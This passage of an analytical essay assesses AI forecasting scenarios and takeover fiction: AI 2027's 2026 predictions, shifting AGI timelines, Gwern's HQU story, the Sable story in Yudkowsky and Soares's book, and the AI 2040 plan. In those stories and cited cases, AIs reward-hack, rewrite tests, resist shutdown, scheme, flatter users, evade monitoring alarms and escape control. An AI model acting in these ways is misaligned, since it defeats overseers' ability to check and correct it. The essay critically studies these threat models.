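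Revenue ran well ahead of AI 2027's predictions. The scenario has the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic at about $65 billion that month, already more than the $55 billion the scenario predicts for the end of the year.

In AI 2027, AI starts to take some jobs and create others, and the market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil". Todd sees no large effect on employment so far. That doesn't refute the scenario, which doesn't predict a large effect for 2026 either. It also gives no checkable threshold for "turmoil".

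AI 2027's clearest political miss is about China. In the scenario, China's leader "sets in motion the nationalization of Chinese AI research" in the middle of 2026, and almost half of the country's computing power for AI goes to a collective led by one company. The best researchers have a year to merge in the story, but the process should have been visible by now. Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

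The predicted time horizon may also be far too high. In February the AI Futures Project said that in a typical run of its original model, at the story's speed, the time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd had predicted six hours and wrote in October that this seemed on track. Steady doubling every 4.5 months from 15 minutes in March 2025 also gives about six hours. METR has revised its tasks since then, so the comparison is rough, but there is little sign so far of the accelerating curve that made 2027 look likely. If METR's estimate of the research speed-up is also right, AI is helping researchers more than the authors would have expected from its time horizon.

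### How the authors' forecasts moved

The authors' forecasts were already later than the story's dates, and they moved later still for most of 2025. They forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, 2028 when the scenario came out, and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's median moved from 2031 at publication to January 2035 by January 2026.

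In 2026 the direction reversed. The project's new model forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the April change. New models had kept METR's time horizon on its fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. After using Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, he also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. Revenue from coding agents had also grown quickly.

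By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had a second method, which avoids the question of what time horizon is enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtracts one so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed, and that the doubling time was five months. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That takes 21 months, until May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the date is November 2027.

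These inputs are still guesses, and the authors remained very uncertain. In August, Lifland gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. The authors described their timelines as slightly shorter than before.

The November update made a bigger change. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely entirely on it than have the world's best human researchers without it. After METR's estimate, everyone in the group thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. In the story it happens in September 2027. They published the update quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors. Forecasters should change their forecasts when they get new evidence,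 but this change depends heavily on one organization's rough estimate for one company.

### A doomsday date withdrawn

In early 2026, before the forecasts moved earlier again, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of the world. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc reported that an AI expert who had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline. In AI 2027, the extinction comes in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

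The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that reporters compared two different quantities. The year in AI 2027's title was the mode at publication, while the newer figures were medians or the output of a model with every input set to its median. Some reporters also attributed a date on the project's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's inputs. Comparing medians shows that Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, a delay of more than two years. The newspapers correctly reported that he had changed his mind, but they misstated by how much and wrongly suggested that he had once been confident of 2027.

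The authors are partly to blame for the confusion. They named the scenario after its modal year, the single most likely one, and they concede that they did not report their old medians very prominently. In November 2025 they added a note to the opening page explaining the difference between the mode and the median.

Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* treated the longer timelines as vindication. He wrote that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and that American policy had been built around a fantasy. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. The AI 2027 team's forecasts for 2026 show the risk of treating one revision as final, though neither the team nor Marcus can yet know who is right about 2027.

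### Whether the story speeds up the race

About a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, and video versions drew millions of views. Lifland told AXRP that the team had hoped for this, because a story feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument does.

Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

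Marcus supports the authors' aim of getting people to act, but he thinks the scenario speeds up the race it warns about. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money by persuading investors that AGI is near, and an outside group that agrees with them gives them free advertising. The plot's rivalry between China and the United States also gives hawks in both countries a reason to spend more on AI and less on making it safe. Marcus would have liked the authors to consider cooperation, such as an international research center for AI safety.

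Kokotajlo and colleagues say that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation", but that describes their intentions, and Marcus is writing about its effects. Vance's reply fits either view, because he took the possibility of a pause seriously but saw it first as a problem of competition with China. But American officials had worried about Chinese technology for years before the scenario appeared, and AI companies already had growing revenue to show investors. Nobody has measured how much the scenario added to officials' worries or to the companies' case to investors. If Marcus is right about the effects, they would be a reason not to publish such a forecast, but not evidence that it is false.

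### What early accuracy says about the later chapters

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe AI 2027's forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded than what follows", because it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. They thought the step from AI that does most of an engineer's job to AI that beats every human at every task could go up to five times faster or slower than they wrote.

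Correct predictions about test scores provide little evidence about this step, because people who disagree about it often make the same predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and the company Mechanize. They disagree about when AI will match people, and an important reason is that they differ over how much benchmarks reveal.

Suppose a reader gives the later chapters a 10% chance of being broadly right. Results like those of 2025 and 2026 might have had an 80% chance of occurring if the chapters are right and a 60% chance if they are wrong, since many skeptics also expected scores and revenue to rise. By Bayes' rule, seeing those results raises the 10% only to about 13%. A large speed-up of research due to AI is better evidence, because skeptics expect it less. Its chance might be 60% if the chapters are right and 20% if they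 are wrong, in which case observing it would raise the 10% to 25%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the difference between the two cases is why METR's November estimate matters more than several correct predictions about revenue.

Kokotajlo told Asterisk that the weight of his first scenario as evidence for his second should be "not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the first scenario but includes more technological changes, such as AIs that never stop learning and entirely new designs.

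The later chapters also depend on the kind of events that Kokotajlo has predicted least well, such as China stealing an AI, a committee deciding whether to slow down, and governments giving machines more and more authority. The most similar event in the chapters on 2026 was the nationalization of Chinese AI research, which did not happen. And nobody can tell from revenue or coding speed whether a superintelligence would want to kill anyone.

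## Stories told to make an argument or a plan

Gwern, and later Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote stories that try to explain why an AI would turn against people, which revenue and test scores can't show. The stories give no dates for their events, so nobody can grade them the way Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*. Readers can still check how well each story supports the claim attached to it.

### Gwern's story and its links

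Gwern calls *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* a "fictional short story" and sets it in "20XX". Gwern says the story is meant to stretch the reader's imagination with a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from ordinary to overwhelming within days. Gwern tries to use only the kinds of neural networks and effects of scale that researchers already knew about in 2022.

A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an automated search for better AI designs and goes out to the bars. The search breeds programs, tests them on a huge range of games and tasks, and gives more computing power to those that earn the most reward. Overnight one of them, HQU, forms a concept of itself as an agent in a world. It then reads an old web page about Clippy, a fictional AI that seems safe at first and later turns on people to make paperclips. HQU notices that its situation looks like Clippy's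 and assigns a probability of 0.001% to the idea that it is Clippy.

That is enough because the possible reward is so large. HQU works out that Clippy could seize the computers that issue its rewards and set the rewards as high as it liked. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a huge reward outweighs a certain, ordinary one if the huge reward is more than 100,000 times as big. HQU therefore starts to favor the actions Clippy would take, then counts those actions as evidence that it is Clippy, which raises the probability it assigns to being Clippy. HQU escapes through a badly built website, spreads across the internet and wipes out humanity. Along the way, it reasons that fiction often predicts the real world, which is close to the mistake Yudkowsky warned about in 2007.

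An annotated version of the story links its technical steps to research papers. In the LessWrong discussion of the story, Gwern said the plot should seem like made-up technobabble on a first reading without the links, and that on a second reading with them, the reader should keep finding papers that support steps that had sounded absurd.

A paper can show that a step is possible, but the story also depends on every step happening in the right order, in one system, before anyone notices. For example, researchers had seen neural networks suddenly master a task after a long stretch without progress, which they call grokking. That makes a sudden jump in HQU's abilities believable, but it doesn't make it likely that the jump would give a small model a concept of itself. Gwern acknowledges this in the story, where experts had thought such a concept would take models at least 100 times larger than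 any in existence, HQU "had a bit of luck", and the preprint that could have warned the researcher comes from a fictional laboratory.

One LessWrong reader called Gwern's links a Gish Gallop, a debating trick of making more weak arguments than an opponent has time to answer. Another replied that the trick depends on switching between unrelated arguments, while Gwern gives one argument with support for each step. The second description is better, but the support is uneven. Gwern cites MuZero, a game-playing program, for the idea that a network can learn to search through future moves internally. LGS, another reader, objected that MuZero's designers had built the search in by hand. The user nostalgebraist answered that MuZero also trains its network to predict what the search will find, so the network might learn some searching of its own. The paper doesn't settle whether it does, and a reader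 who only saw the link would not know that the question is open. Another reader, who knew many of the cited papers, could not work out how HQU's layers of training fit together.

Several readers doubted the step in which HQU decides it might be Clippy. One suggested that if reading about a bad AI can make a model bad, people could fill the internet with stories about friendly ones. Another pointed out that HQU's training makes it seek reward, and it copies Clippy's plan from the web page because that plan promises more of it. A story about a friendly AI offers no comparable reward.

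### The single-actor objection

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The Narrative*, LessWrong user George3d6 went through Gwern's story and argued that each step was impossible. The main objection was that Gwern imagines a "single actor world". If a general-purpose AI can find valuable security flaws, George3d6 argued, thousands of AIs built for that job will have found them already, and somebody will have exploited or fixed them. George3d6 also thought that Gwern used "intelligence" to skip over hard problems, most of which require long experimentation and a new understanding of the world, not just a bit more cleverness.

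Commenters argued about the story's portrayal of both AI and computer security. One noted that GPT-2, a general language model, had beaten specialized models at many language tasks. Another said that companies find software flaws and sell them to governments without telling the software's makers, so the flaws stay unfixed. A commenter who defended general-purpose AI still found it somewhat implausible that one engineer would train such a system while no specialized rivals existed.

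Gwern has turned out to be closer on the first point. The leading models of 2026 are general-purpose, and security researchers use them to find serious flaws in common software. Models have also learned to cheat for reward, as HQU does. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of Claude models that rewrote the tests meant to check their code. This cheating doesn't support the strangest step in the plot, where HQU suspects that it is Clippy, because a model can rewrite tests without any such suspicion.

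George3d6 was closer to the truth about the single actor. HQU comes from a small overnight run and gets far ahead of every other AI within days, while in 2025 the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals. Events have also happened in a different order. HQU takes over much of the internet while it still can't solve any of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Real AI solved one in September 2026, and no such takeover had happened before then.

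Neither side could test the story's ending. Readers asked how an AI that controls the internet would get anything built. One reader, PoignardAzur, accepted that it could kill everyone but thought it would then struggle to keep mines and power plants running and computers repaired with whatever robots already existed.

### What a parable can show

Yudkowsky and Soares use much shorter stories as well. Every chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with a parable, according to *Book Review* (Miller, 2025), a critical review. The one in chapter 5 is about birdlike aliens who care deeply that the number of stones in a nest is prime, so they consider seven right and eight wrong.

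The aliens might expect any intelligent creature to come to agree with them. People are intelligent, know which numbers are prime, and could learn to predict exactly which nests the aliens would admire. They would still build their own houses without counting the stones, because nothing they want from a house depends on the number. The reader is supposed to put humanity in the aliens' place and AI in humanity's. An AI could understand perfectly well what makes human lives go well and have no reason to bring it about. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review in Asterisk, quotes the conclusion that an AI with "strange alien purposes" wouldn't happen to fill the future with flourishing people, any more than people happen to live in houses with a prime number of stones.

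The parable is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence leads to kindness, but it gives no reason to think an AI's purposes would be strange. The aliens share no history with people, whereas companies train AI on an enormous amount of human writing, which Clara Collier argues contains human values and ways of thinking. She adds that when chatbots have behaved badly, their motives have been easy to recognize. For example, they flatter people because flattery keeps people using the product. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue elsewhere in the book that training produces goals nobody intended, but a reader who takes that premise from the parable accepts it without seeing the argument.

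Parables are also easy to write. Miller opened his own review with one, about an adventurer who finds a sealed brass vessel in a desert ruin.

### Sable and the easy call

The second of the book's three parts is a single story. A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, for 16 hours overnight on a large set of math problems. Sable reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words, and as its way of thinking changes, the company's alarms stop detecting dangerous thoughts. Sable escapes Galvanic's control, grows more powerful while a pandemic weakens humanity, and becomes a superintelligence that leaves nobody alive.

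Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that this scenario "isn't a prediction". They accept that any one detailed path is very unlikely and call its details hard calls. An easy call is an outcome that almost every path leads to, so a person can predict it without knowing the path.

They illustrate this with a chess game against a far stronger player. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, 400 gives 0.91 and 800 gives 0.99. But the moves are still unpredictable, because if each position allows about 30 legal moves, the next four moves can go in about 800,000 ways. The weaker player can therefore be nearly certain of losing without knowing how it will happen.

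The distinction is sound, and it is a fair reply to critics who think an unlikely detail in the Sable story refutes the book. But the chess prediction is easy for reasons that don't all apply to a conflict with a superintelligence. Ratings summarize thousands of past games, the rules make the players opponents, and skill decides nearly everything. There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and it is in dispute whether an AI would be playing against people at all. Collier doubts that skill would matter as much as it does in chess, because taking over the world may depend on experiments and data that no amount of thinking can replace. Biologists have told her that the kind of bioengineering in such stories would take many slow rounds of laboratory work.

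So the case has to rest on the arguments in the book's first part, which *Why did you pick this setup?* says "are what ultimately carry the case". Roughly, the book argues that companies grow AIs by training rather than designing them piece by piece, so the AIs end up with goals nobody chose. It adds that a future with people in it is not the best way to reach such goals, and that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to get its way. None of these premises depends on the story of Galvanic and Sable.

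Yudkowsky and Soares think ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, because they would show many routes to ruin, though the book had no room for them. But a hundred stories by the same two writers would mostly show what those writers find plausible. They also challenge skeptics to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, which is a better test. In their experience, the hopeful stories make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. However, they judge what is realistic by the arguments in the book's first part, so the exercise can't give those arguments much independent support.

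### Whether Sable needs a sudden jump

Collier mainly objects that the story depends on fast takeoff, a rapid leap from AI that is worse than people at most intellectual tasks to AI that is better. By her count, the book spends two sentences on it in the introduction and never defends it. The assumption matters because Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, people can study systems that are nearly as capable and learn from their failures. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't require a fast takeoff.

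In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording but still objected that Sable wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape. A defender replied that she had misread the book. It mentions that AIs had thought about avoiding retraining as far back as 2024, and Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had built the system that reasons in numbers. On this reading, Sable is somewhat better than earlier AIs, and some version has to be the first to succeed.

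Another commenter accepted the correction but thought part of her point was still right. When Sable's thinking shifts to something like a new language, its abilities improve and the alarms fail at the same moment. A more gradual story might have separated the two events. The commenter also thought the plot didn't need the coincidence, since a harmless-looking update might break the alarms without adding any new ability.

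Collier's strongest reply is that the story's choice of adjectives decides the outcome in advance. Sable has "deep" capabilities and Galvanic relies on "shallow" tricks, so the tricks are bound to fail. She called this "a parable, not an argument". Her criticism holds against the claim in the book's title, that safeguards must fail, but it is much weaker against the claim that they might. Collier accepts that the risk is unacceptably high.

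The story also has only one AI as capable as Sable. Asked why, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "In part because it's realistic." That is a claim about the real future, and readers can fairly hold them to it. George3d6 objected to the same assumption in Gwern's story. Rival AIs might expose a dangerous AI or hold it back, but they would be less help if none of them cared about people either. A commenter on George3d6's post made this point by comparing them to competing companies that still cooperate on national defense. Having a single AI simplifies the plot, and the danger could remain with several, but that case needs a separate argument.

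The authors sketch other ways the story could begin, including one with no breakthrough. AI spreads slowly through the economy and people fix each problem as it appears, until the AIs could push humanity aside if they acted together. A fuller version of this scenario would answer Collier, who wants to know why the fixes would stop working, but the authors don't explain that.

### Reviewers and Yudkowsky's own warning

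Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagree about how much its storytelling matters. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) ran under a line calling the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis" and bad geopolitics. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book instead offers "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets style aside and says the only question that matters is whether the book is right.

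The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommend it to general readers, though Collier reports that they disagree with some details and are much less certain of the main premise. She thinks the details are too important to set aside, because a story with one unstoppable AI and a story with several weaker ones call for different policies. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, which makes more sense if the danger is a single AI that can improve itself on little hardware.

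The book mostly avoids the logical error that Yudkowsky himself warned about in using fictional evidence. Its authors don't offer Sable as a past case to learn from, and they tried to show Sable having several options at each stage. The book doesn't escape the psychological half of the warning. Its authors write that the danger feels much more real to some people who vividly imagine one path to ruin, and Yudkowsky's 2007 essays treated that feeling as a reason for caution. They also remark that their story is "more plausible, and thus less realistic" than the truth would be, since the real future will be full of odd details that readers would reject.

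A later video retelling of the Sable story brought in more outside evidence. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video's makers changed Sable to be more like current AI systems. The sources in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* include experiments in which real models resisted shutdown or schemed against their instructions. Gwern's links support the HQU story in the same way.

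### A plan in the form of a story

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario they present as what should happen, not what will. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and delay it until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the scenario "a wish list".

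The AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt the plan but doesn't expect them to. It does, however, count the effects that follow in the story as predictions. These are conditional forecasts of what would happen if governments adopted the plan.

The AI Futures Project chose a story because of a practice it calls scenario scrutiny, which means testing a policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it works. Its paper *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies this to the goal of beating China to human-level AI. The paper borrows a question from Gwern about what the winner would do in the year before China caught up, which people who just say "win the race" never have to answer. It is also hard to write a plausible story in which retraining programs help workers who lose their jobs to AI, because the writer has to name the new jobs and explain why AI can't do those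 as well.

The method changed the team's own plan. The writers wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but then realized that neither could check whether the other was cheating, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. So they added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it. This is better evidence for the method than any of the invented examples, because the writing exposed a gap in a plan the team already liked.

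Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid, which helps a client reject bad bids but isn't a reason to accept one. It also warns that writers may overestimate how likely their own scenario is, as the experts Tetlock studied did.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects that a story can't stress-test a policy if the writer assumes the political change the policy depends on. A reader of the launch post similarly complained that the story assumes political leaders will see AI the way safety researchers do by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies.

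Anyone testing a policy has to assume that somebody adopts it, so the assumption is fair up to a point. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without predicting whether the city will pay for it. But a treaty holds only if the governments that signed it keep wanting it. The team's own method requires asking whether each country would be better off breaking the deal, and the answer depends partly on what made the leaders sign.

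According to Friedman, the authors individually give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and they estimate a chance of about 48% that the deal would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. If the 48% applies to a deal already in force, the chance of getting a deal that holds up for a decade is between about 2% and 8%. Odds that low would discredit a forecast but are less damaging to a recommendation, since one purpose of publishing a plan is to raise the chance that somebody follows it. They also mean that the story's predictions will probably never be tested, because if the two governments make no deal, nobody can check what was supposed to follow from it.
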